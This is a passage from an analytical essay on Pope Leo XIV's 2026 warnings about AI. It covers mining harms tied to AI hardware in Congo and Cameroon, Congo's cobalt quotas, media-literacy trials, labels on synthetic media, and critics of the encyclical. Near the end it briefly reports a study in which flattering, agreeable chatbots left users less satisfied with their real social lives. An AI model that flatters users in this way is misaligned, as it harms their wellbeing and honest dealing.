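AI's share looks larger if one counts only new demand, which matters more than existing demand to a village beside a planned mine. The IEA expects the world's annual copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, and the 512,000 tonnes for data centres would be about 7 per cent of that increase. But the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes about three-quarters of the growth in demand for copper, battery metals and rare earths in 2025 to the energy sector, including electric cars. Much of the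 mining that troubles Leo thus serves the move away from fossil fuels, which the Church supports.

### Coltan, capacitors and the war in eastern Congo

The case against AI is strongest for tantalum. The metal is used to make very small, reliable capacitors, which store a little electric charge and release it when a chip suddenly needs more. The boards that hold Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carry as many as 25 tantalum capacitors, according to *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026) by Argus, which reports on commodity prices. Argus calls data centre construction a major source of tantalum demand in 2025 and 2026.

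Friedline estimates that Congo mined 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes in 2025, Rwanda 400 and Nigeria 390. The Rwandan figure is doubtful, because smugglers bring ore into Rwanda from rebel-held parts of Congo and export it. Much of the smuggled ore comes from Rubaya, a group of hillside mines in North Kivu. The M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda supports, took Rubaya in 2024. United Nations investigators estimated that year that the rebels were collecting at least 800,000 dollars a month by taxing the coltan trade there.

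The tantalum market is small enough for AI companies to move the price, even though tantalum is only a small part of the cost of a capacitor and a capacitor is a tiny part of the cost of a server. At November 2025 prices, the world's yearly output of tantalum ore was worth about 550 million dollars. In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend about 500 billion dollars that year, mostly on computing. Roughly a thousandth of that would have bought all the ore.

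Tantalite prices rose steeply, but AI was only one reason. They had already been climbing since August 2025 when a landslide struck Rubaya at the end of January 2026. Shivaprasad and Sinha report in *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* that by March, after another landslide, European prices were 90 per cent higher than at the start of the year and the highest in more than two decades. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the rise was due to data centres. The traders who told Argus to expect huge orders had an interest in high prices.

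A higher price makes Rubaya more valuable to whoever controls it. The mine fits Leo's remark in Bamenda, quoted by DW, that stolen resources pay for weapons and so keep up "an endless cycle of destabilization and death". But the fighting in eastern Congo grew out of the Rwandan genocide and older disputes over land and citizenship, and it began long before there were AI data centres. During the dotcom boom around 2000, demand for electronics set off a similar rush for coltan in the middle of an earlier war. That rush is better evidence for Leo's charge against the digital revolution than for a charge against AI.

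Manufacturers could also use less of the metal. Friedline lists aluminium, ceramics and niobium as substitutes in capacitors, though they cost more or perform worse.

### The damage on record

In 2018 a Congolese and Belgian team led by Célestin Banza Lubaba Nkulu published a study of pollution from cobalt mining in Kasulo, a district of Kolwezi, Congo, where residents had dug for cobalt beneath their own houses. Children there had about ten times as much cobalt in their urine as children in a nearby district without mining, and their DNA showed signs of damage. The study covered fewer than a hundred people, too few to show how widespread the problem is.

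Accidents can spread pollution much further. In February 2025 a waste dam failed at a Chinese-owned copper plant in Zambia, across the border from Congo's copper mines. About 50 million litres of acidic waste flowed into a stream that feeds the Kafue, Zambia's most important river. Fish died far downstream, and the city of Kitwe had to shut off its water supply.

The best-known figure on child labour is UNICEF's estimate that about 40,000 children worked in the mines of southern Congo, many of them in cobalt. It dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, and there is no good recent count. Most of these children worked in artisanal mining, where people dig with hand tools and sell to traders. The Cobalt Institute estimates that artisanal miners produced less than 2 per cent of Congo's cobalt at the end of 2024, when prices were very low. Such a small share can still involve many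 people, because each person produces so little by hand. Prices have since risen steeply, which gives families a reason to return to mining.

Mines also kill people directly. In November 2025, at least 32 people died at the Kalando copper and cobalt site, in the south, when a makeshift bridge collapsed under miners running in panic. Officials appointed by the M23 said the January landslide at Rubaya killed more than 200 people. The diggers there were working in wet ground, without the supports or drainage an industrial mine would have.

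In Cameroon, where Leo spoke, most of the mining harm comes from gold. In the country's East Region, small companies with excavators, many of them Chinese-run, dig pits along rivers and often leave them open. The pits fill with water, and people drown in them. Others die when the sides collapse while they search for leftover gold. FODER, a Cameroonian environmental group, has recorded more than a hundred deaths at such sites over the past decade or so. Miners also use mercury to collect gold dust, and the mercury then poisons water and fish.

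Gold mining has damaged rivers in eastern Cameroon, but AI has very little to do with it. Electronics and other technology use about 7 per cent of the world's gold, according to the World Gold Council, and AI servers account for only part of that. Nearly all the rest goes to jewellery, investors and central banks.

### Congo's export quotas and its agreement with the United States

Congo's government has shown that a poor country can change the terms of the trade. It banned cobalt exports on 22 February 2025, when the price was so low that some producers could barely cover their costs. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and up to 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027. The yearly quota is less than half of what the country mines. During 2025, the price of cobalt hydroxide, the form Congo mostly exports, rose from 5.90 to 25.25 dollars a pound.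 At the higher price, the yearly quota is worth about 80 per cent more than everything Congo mined in 2024 would be at the lower price.

The government also requires companies to pay a 10 per cent royalty before they export, and in April 2026 it set up a state reserve of cobalt and other minerals. It has renewed a plan to make a state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt, the only legal buyer of artisanal cobalt. That would make it easier to trace where the metal comes from and perhaps to keep children out of the mines.

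The quotas do little for the rivers near the mines because they limit what companies may sell, not what they may dig. The Cobalt Institute points out that companies can now save money by leaving unsold cobalt in their tailings, which would add metal to the waste. Scarcity may also lead buyers to turn to other suppliers or to batteries without cobalt. Indonesia supplied about as much cobalt to the world market as Congo did in 2025, and battery makers in China increasingly do without the metal.

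Under its agreement with the United States, Congo exchanges minerals for investment and diplomatic help. In June 2025 Congo and Rwanda signed an American-brokered peace accord, which called for an end to support for armed groups. On 4 December Félix Tshisekedi, Congo's president, signed a strategic partnership in Washington that gives American investors early access to selected mineral deposits. The American government wants supplies that do not pass through China, which refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, and it counts AI among the industries that need them.

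It is too early to judge the partnership. The M23 captured the city of Uvira within days of the ceremony and still held Rubaya when the landslides struck. In February 2026 Congo's mines minister said the country would look for other partners if the American plan failed. New investors could bring safer mines, but they could also speed up digging in a country that already struggles to inspect its mines.

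### Does the fault lie with governments?

Defenders of mining can argue that poverty and lasting damage come from officials who steal the revenue or fail to enforce the law, rather than from mining itself. Mining funds much of Congo's state budget and provides most of its exports, and artisanal mining supports families who have no other paid work. Botswana spent its diamond money on roads and schools and became one of Africa's richer countries. On this view, a boycott by technology companies would only take away the income.

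Equatorial Guinea, the last country on Leo's journey, supports the point about theft. USCCB's *With outcries against corruption throughout Africa, pope softens speech in Equatorial Guinea* (2026) notes that oil has given it one of the highest national incomes per person in Africa. Yet more than half of its nearly two million people live in poverty, and rights groups and court cases in France and Spain have documented how oil money enriched the ruling Obiang family, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cameroon has a similar problem with gold. In 2023 it declared exports of about 22 kilograms, while its trading partners recorded imports of about 15 tonnes from Cameroon. Undeclared gold yields no export taxes that could pay for repairing rivers.

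But the companies that buy and trade minerals have helped to corrupt those governments. In 2022 Glencore, the Swiss company that runs two of Congo's largest cobalt and copper mines, pleaded guilty in the United States to a bribery scheme that covered seven countries, including Congo, Cameroon and Equatorial Guinea. AFP was wrong to link Leo's remark on corruption to the mining industry, though such a criticism of the industry would be fair.

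Buyers also gain from weak enforcement, even when they bribe nobody. A mine that doesn't treat its waste water can sell its copper for less, and its buyers share the saving. By this reasoning, a technology company that buys 2 per cent of the world's copper owes roughly 2 per cent of the unpaid cost, regardless of who governs Congo. That is a modest debt for the richest companies in the world, and its size doesn't excuse them from paying it.

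Companies answer that they check their suppliers. Outside assessments covered 78 per cent of the world's mined cobalt in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute, whose members sell it. But a river near a mine may still be acidic even if the supply chain has been assessed. Rubaya, where AI's link to the harm is strongest, is outside every official checking scheme, yet its ore still reaches China, the largest consumer of tantalum.

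### What Leo said in Angola and Equatorial Guinea

Leo returned to mining the day after the university speech, and blamed both foreigners and local rulers. In Luanda on 18 April, he told Angola's president and diplomats that people had too often looked to their lands in order to take from them. In the Holy See Press Office's official English text, he asked how many deaths and "social and environmental disasters" had come from a "logic of extractivism". By extractivism he seems to have meant an economy that treats a country mainly as a source of materials to extract, and he said it supports a kind of development that "discriminates and excludes".

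Michael West Media's *Pope in Angola decries ‘despots’ who exploit resources* (2026) interpreted Pope Leo's phrase "powerful interests" as an apparent reference to foreign companies in oil, diamonds and other minerals. He probably also meant Angola's own leaders. In the same speech he condemned the "arrogance of a few" and forms of slavery imposed by a wealthy elite, and he told those in authority to put the common good before their own. By some local estimates, 52 per cent of Angolans under 25 have no job, so his hosts could hardly have missed the criticism. USCCB's *In Angola, Catholic Church steps in to give a voice* connects the speech with the Church's work for communities near the mines.

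On 20 April, in Saurimo, in Angola's diamond country, Leo denounced those who exploit the vulnerable and warned against the illusions of wealth, according to Aleteia's *In land of diamonds, Pope Leo denounces exploitation* (2026). The next day, in Malabo, he told Equatorial Guinea's authorities that the struggle for oil and mineral deposits often drives armed conflict, with no regard for international law or the right of peoples to govern themselves. Reuters' *From Africa, Pope Leo warns humanity's future is 'tragically compromised'* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer report that he called this the "colonization" of those deposits. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV in Equatorial Guinea warns against profaning God’s name* (2026) uses "exploitation", a milder word that points less plainly at foreign powers.

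In the Malabo speech, Leo also drew his closest link between technology and mining after Yaoundé. According to Agenzia Fides, he said rapid technological change had accelerated speculation, which seemed to push aside the care of creation, the rights of local communities, the dignity of labour and public health. This is more precise than his sentence to the students because he described how a technology could harm places that supply only a little of what it needs. Investors who expect a boom bid up prices and rush to open mines before anyone has consulted the people who live there. The tantalum market in early 2026 is a fair example, because traders were already counting on orders for data centres.

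## What did he want done, and would it work?

In Yaoundé Leo asked only for education. He wanted Catholic universities to teach students to recognise the commercial interests, biases and power behind digital systems. From May onwards he also asked governments for laws, independent oversight and international institutions. Trials suggest that people can learn to judge news better, even in poor rural schools, but short lessons often fail or have effects that wear off within weeks. There is much less evidence that such teaching reduces hostility between people. Changing how feeds and chatbots work would reach more people, but Leo has said little about which changes he wants.

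### What Leo asked of the university

Leo wanted students to learn more than how to spot fakes. If the university taught a computing class the way he described, students would still learn to write a ranking algorithm, but they would also work out how the company that runs it makes money. To understand embedded bias, they could read *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women. The class could then discuss power by asking who chose the training photographs and who a woman in Yaoundé could complain to.

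He also wanted students to have spiritual guidance, campus ministry and time for reflection, according to the Holy See Press Office's text. A secular university could adopt the computing class but not all of these other measures.

Leo made no specific request of AI companies, lawmakers or mining firms in the speech. On mining, he told the students only not to look away. He was speaking to a university, so his silence on laws doesn't mean he thought they were useless. But education is a slow answer to a problem he described as already under way, and few people would receive it directly, since only about one young person in ten in sub-Saharan Africa goes on to higher education. Most of the effect would have to come later, through graduates who become teachers, officials and priests. The Church could reach more people through the tens of thousands of schools it runs in Africa.

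### What the encyclical added

Leo's demands widened within a month. On 14 May, at La Sapienza University in Rome, he called for more oversight of military AI so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility" (Washington Examiner, *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech*, 2026). He also approved a commission of seven Vatican bodies to share information about AI and work on rules for its use inside the Holy See. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May.

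In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, delivered on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI needs to be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The comparison makes his moral aim clear, but the methods of nuclear disarmament would be harder to apply to AI, because inspectors can count warheads and uranium is hard to enrich, while anyone can download a capable language model.

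One sentence in the launch speech summarizes steps 2 to 5 of the Yaoundé argument: "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk". Leo also told his audience not to fear AI, repeating his encouragement to the students in Cameroon.

The encyclical is about 42,300 words long. In August, Leo XIV cited the paragraphs he thought mattered most to lawmakers (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). The table compares them with the closest ideas in the Yaoundé speech.

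| Paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* | What Leo cited them for | Closest idea in Yaoundé |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | The choice between a new Tower of Babel and a civilization where technology serves everyone | A "new humanism" |
| 95, 150, 171 | Algorithms that decide who is seen, platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and systems put before workers' dignity | "Forms of power"; interaction that is "optimized" |
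| 106 | Strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept responsibility | Education, which covers only the informed users |
| 107 | Open discussion of the ethical frameworks in AI, under shared standards of social justice | "Embedded biases" |
| 178–179 | Poor countries' growing dependence on rich ones, and a new colonialism | The pursuit of raw materials |

The biggest change is in paragraph 106 of the encyclical, where informed users are one of four requirements and the state is responsible for the other three. In the Yaoundé speech, everything depended on the user's education.

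The encyclical also covers two matters that Leo left out in Yaoundé. It criticises deepfakes in politics and warns that AI systems spread misinformation and prioritise conflict, according to Reuters' *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026). That warning is easier to support than his argument that simulation leads step by step to violence, because Twitter's algorithm did promote angrier posts in 2023.

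The Congolese theologian Léocadie Lushombo, who spoke at the encyclical's launch, endorsed its criticism of how outsiders exploit Africa. In an interview with Vatican News, reprinted as Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), she said that Africa does not exist merely for others to mine. Leo also apologised in the encyclical for the Church's part in slavery, which made his warnings about a new colonialism harder to dismiss as hypocrisy.

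### From Geneva to the call for institutions

Leo presented the encyclical to different audiences over the following months. In July, his *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) introduced it to AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed the message for him. According to the extract in Mercy World's *Pope on AI* (2026), troubling accounts of the misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas" helped prompt the encyclical.

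On 21 August he addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic politicians and the kind of audience he had lacked in Yaoundé. He told them that their task was to guide innovation wisely, without hindering it. He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, make the use of new technology transparent and ensure that it strengthens democracy, but he did not say what any of these laws should contain.

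In the same address he warned that AI could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". In Yaoundé he had condemned the damage from mining, but now he worried that poor countries would come to rely on rich ones for the technology. A country can suffer either harm without the other, since Congo supplies cobalt whether or not its people use AI, and a country with no mines can still depend on a foreign company's software.

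Leo also returned to simulation, saying AI must not erode family life by reducing people and relationships "to data and simulations". Christopher Hale, the American commentator on Leo, saw little new in the address. He told Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, that "no one reads a 200-page encyclical", so popes bring out different parts of one over the following months.

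Leo's statements in September were more general. An AI company could agree with his short message to AI4Peace, a conference in Rome, without changing any of its products. A priest from the Pontifical Academy for Life read the message out on September 21. Reuters reported that Leo asked for AI that serves human dignity and strengthens "the bonds that unite the human family".

Four days later he spoke in France at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Euronews' *AI must serve humans* (2026) reports his warning that AI could become "an instrument of domination and injustice". CNA's *Pope Leo warns that AI is creating 'paradise of machines'* (2026) reports that he also spoke of a "paradise of machines" and an "urgent need for education in ethical discernment". So he was still calling for education, as he had in Yaoundé, but had added laws. On 28 September he said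 that concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" but that he was not in "panic mode", according to CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026).

He made his most practical statement on 30 October to a group of AI scientists. Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) that he thought many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, but that the world lacked institutions, above all international ones, to put them into practice. He wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure who is responsible for what they do.

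His nuclear comparison suggests one model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check what governments declare. But that agency works because states signed treaties that let the inspectors in, and a pope can only urge states to sign similar treaties for AI.

### Can people learn discernment?

Researchers use the word "discernment" more narrowly than Leo does, usually to mean how much more people believe true news than false news. A course can improve this kind of discernment without improving anyone's conscience, but it is the part of Leo's remedy that trials can test.

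Very short lessons sometimes help people spot false news. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Andrew Guess, Michael Lerner and colleagues tested a list of tips that Facebook had published. The tips improved discernment by 26.5 per cent among Americans and by 17.5 per cent among well-educated Indians online. Part of the American effect was still measurable several weeks later. The tips also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream headlines, but they increased doubt about false ones more. They made no difference in a mostly rural part of northern India.

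A single longer lesson may do no better. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Sumitra Badrinathan, 2021) reports a trial with 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar, some of whom received about an hour of teaching in person. On average, the people who were taught became no better at identifying false stories, and supporters of the governing party among them became worse at recognising those that suited their side.

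Badrinathan later returned to Bihar with Priyadarshi Amar, Simon Chauchard and Florian Sichart to try something closer to what Leo proposed. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025) describes a four-month classroom course on health misinformation, which they tested with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils who took it became clearly better at telling true claims from false ones and relied less on unreliable sources. Four months after the course ended, they were still better at judging claims, including political ones, which the course did not cover, and their parents had improved as well.

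This is the best evidence for Leo's remedy. The pupils lived in one of India's poorest states, and they applied what they learned to another subject and passed it on to other people, as people in Central Africa would need to do. The two Bihar trials suggest that the length of the teaching matters, although the participants in the second were also younger and were taught in a school. Guanxiong Huang, Wufan Jia and Wenting Yu (2024) reviewed 49 experiments and also found that several sessions worked better than one.

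Another method is to warn people about manipulation before they meet it. Psychologists call this inoculation because people see a weak example of a trick and an explanation of how it works. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made five short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and emotional language. Viewers who saw the videos as YouTube advertisements became about 5 per cent better at recognising the tricks. A video on scapegoating is directly relevant to step 4 because it teaches people to notice when someone is telling them whom to fear. However, the team tested viewers within a day, and only on whether they could name the trick.

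The effect fades unless people get reminders. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) reported five experiments with 11,759 people. The effects of written and video warnings could last about a month, while those of games that teach the same tricks seemed to fade faster. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) re-examined earlier studies of such games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling false ones from true.

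Several African trials have had encouraging results. In Kenya, Susan Athey and colleagues (2023) sent people short courses by text message. A course on how posts manipulate emotions reduced people's willingness to share misinformation more than one on reasoning about whether a post was true. The emotions course also fits Leo's account of fear better than a purely intellectual remedy would.

For *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (2025), Jeremy Bowles and colleagues encouraged people in South Africa to read or listen to fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. Participants became better at spotting false claims they had not met before, especially if they received short texts instead of podcasts. They did not change which media they used, so they remained in any bubble they were already in. In Zimbabwe, Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu (2020) found that WhatsApp messages from a trusted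 local organisation improved people's knowledge of COVID-19. The Church is also a trusted local organisation in much of Central Africa, and that trust may matter more than the content of any syllabus.

None of these trials took place at a Catholic university or used AI video of the quality now available. They show that people can learn some discernment, but not that graduates would keep it throughout their careers.

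### Encounter and honesty

Leo also expected the university to bring different people together, and a trial in Nigeria comes close to testing that. In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran a 16-week computer course for young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a city with a history of deadly religious riots, and randomly assigned them to mixed or single-religion classes. At the end, men from the mixed classes were as prejudiced as those from the single-religion classes, but they discriminated less against people of the other religion in games played for money.

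The result is useful to Leo because he feared that people in bubbles would turn to violence, and fair behaviour can prevent violence even among people who still distrust each other. A university in Yaoundé might achieve something similar by teaching French and English speakers in the same room, but probably not by merely lecturing them about bubbles.

Leo's hope that education can produce honest officials also has some support. In *Proud to Belong*, Donna Harris and colleagues studied Ghanaian traffic police twenty months after ethics training. The trained officers disapproved more strongly of misconduct and cheated less in a laboratory game that rewarded cheating, but nobody knows whether they also took fewer bribes at the roadside. Still, this kind of training could eventually help the towns near Africa's mines, which need inspectors who refuse bribes.

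### Changing the feed, the label or the law

Changing a system may be more efficient than teaching each user to resist it. The gentler rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had only a small effect on polarization, but users did not have to learn anything, and a platform could apply such a ranking to hundreds of millions of people at once.

It is hard to make a company do this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user. But users have to choose it, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm did not undo its earlier effect on people's opinions. A law requiring platforms to measure and reduce hostility would do more, but it would also give regulators a say in what counts as hostile, which is dangerous where the government is a party to the conflict.

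Labels on synthetic media are easier to legislate. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. But viewers can learn from a label only how an image was made, not whether what it shows is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 British and American participants. Participants trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them.

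Labels may also fail to stop persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points, and whether readers knew that AI had written them made no significant difference. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a misdeed. Many let the confession influence their judgement of the person even after an explicit warning that the video was fake.

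Labelling also requires knowing which content is synthetic. Pangram, a program meant to detect AI writing, flagged several paragraphs of Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* as machine-written. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic doubted the result and pointed to a report that Leo had written the encyclical with pen and paper.

None of this does much about step 1, because people who prefer a chatbot's company already know it is a chatbot. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. The reminder to take a break is closer to Leo's concern than the reminder that the chatbot isn't human. A rule against excessive flattery would be closer still, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became less satisfied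 with their real social lives. Such a rule would be hard to write, because regulators would have to define flattery, and many customers want to be flattered.

In Cameroon, stronger laws also carry a political risk. In November 2018 the authorities arrested the journalist Mimi Mefo and accused her of spreading false news after she shared reports that blamed soldiers for the death of an American missionary. They freed her within days, following protests. Peter Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues (2021) counted 17 laws and regulations against false information in eleven other African countries in 2016, and 31 in 2020. Leo's request for "independent" oversight therefore matters. If a ministry controls the oversight, it can use a law against fakes to silence accurate reporting, which would leave citizens with even less contact with reality.

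### Is the Pope out of his depth?

Leo has no training in computer science, as he acknowledged at the launch. He said that the Church has no "technical answers" and does not want to replace the experts, but that it has something to say about what human beings are.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, supported him at the same event. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, said that people who want to leave AI to computer scientists like him are mistaken. He argued that engineers can build a model, but what character it should have is a question for the humanities, religion and society at large. He also admitted that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and he asked for informed critics who would say when the companies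 were failing.

Olah's support was also good publicity for Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion that year. But he was admitting a weakness of his own company, which makes him more credible. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) pairs his admission with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies are themselves "the next tier of risk". Wagman suggests governments should ask what the Vatican and Silicon Valley know that governments do not.

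The objection about Leo's competence still has some force. Popes usually make moral claims, such as that people should not lose their freedom to machines. But Leo's claim that simulation weakens discernment is a factual one, and his office doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

In *RTMH*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks Olah's remarks contradict paragraph 99, which Mowshowitz considers the encyclical's central point. Olah's disagreement with the encyclical is probably about what AI systems are. He said that his researchers keep finding internal states in them that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He did not know what this meant but thought it deserved continued discernment. Leo's October warning about rights for AI points the other way, but the two positions can coexist, because someone can be unsure whether a machine feels anything and still hold its makers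 responsible for what it does.

### Too gloomy, or too mild?

Leo's critics contradict one another. According to Gioino, Vance praised the encyclical, while others in the Trump administration, which has loosened federal rules on AI, dismissed its warning. Mowshowitz thought part of its message could do good within a balanced view of technology, but that Europe had shown the danger of losing that balance. The Catholic writer Matthew Walther, by contrast, complained in The New York Times that the encyclical was "disappointingly measured and cautious".

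The charge of gloom is fair to the Yaoundé speech but less fair to Leo's later remarks. In Yaoundé he mentioned the attractions of the digital revolution but named no specific good that AI could do the students, although conversations with chatbots had already led some people to give up conspiracy theories. At the launch he spoke of engineers working on technology "capable of alleviating immense suffering", and his September remark about panic was presumably meant for listeners who had heard only the warnings.

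Vagueness is a more serious fault. Ned Desmond, in First Things, a conservative religious magazine, called the encyclical a possible "missed opportunity". He also saw a "blind spot" in its main image, Nehemiah rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem. Leo used Nehemiah to say that everyone should do their part, which gives regulators no indication of where to begin.

Leo XIV's defenders can point to *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII said that employers owed workers enough to live on and that workers could form associations, but he set no wage. Catholic unions and political parties worked out the details later. By that standard, general principles in the first year are normal. But working out the details took decades, and AI companies release new models every few months.

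Hale thinks Leo's influence lies elsewhere. He told Gioino that religious language could bring into the American mainstream a criticism of technology companies that would otherwise stay on the left, and that the companies are not used to an opponent who "cannot be bought off". Hale admires Leo, and no one has measured whether Leo has changed a law or a product.

### Does Africa need more AI, not less?

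For many Africans, the difficulty is getting access to AI at all. Fewer than four in ten people on the continent were online in 2025, compared with about three-quarters of the world. People in a village without reliable electricity are unlikely to substitute chatbots for human company, and their children may lose more by having no good tutor than by using an AI one.

A trial in Nigeria shows what they might be missing. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran six weeks of after-school sessions in Benin City in which secondary school pupils practised English with a chatbot (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). On a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, these pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils who had not taken part. That would move an average pupil past about 12 per cent of the class, a large gain for such a short programme.

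Lushombo, who visits Congo twice a year, sees drawbacks to access. She told Vatican News that Africans are becoming "mere consumers of whatever the tech giants offer us" and pay for it each time they buy data for their phones. Even in rural Congo, she said, community life is weakening and many people look first to their phones for answers. Her firsthand account resembles step 1 of Leo's argument, but it is about phones in general and includes no measurements. She suggests that parishes hold meetings about AI and teach young people about the media, which would reach many people who will never attend a university.

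The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane had made a similar argument in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), before Leo spoke of economic colonialism. She wrote that software built in the West often suits African problems badly, and that importing it holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign companies, so access on their terms is part of the problem. Olah, speaking from the companies' side, said that a few rich countries dominate AI development and that nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest.

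These replies do not remove the objection. A pupil in Benin City who learns English from an American chatbot is better off than one who learns nothing, even if a Nigerian chatbot would be better still. Leo said nothing in Yaoundé about electricity, data prices or software in African languages, though problems with these limit his listeners' neighbours more than simulation does. But he did not tell the students to avoid AI, and he wanted the university to train "pioneers" of the digital revolution. In the Nigerian trial, teachers stayed in the room and guided the pupils' work with the chatbot, so the pupils learned from both a person and the new technology.
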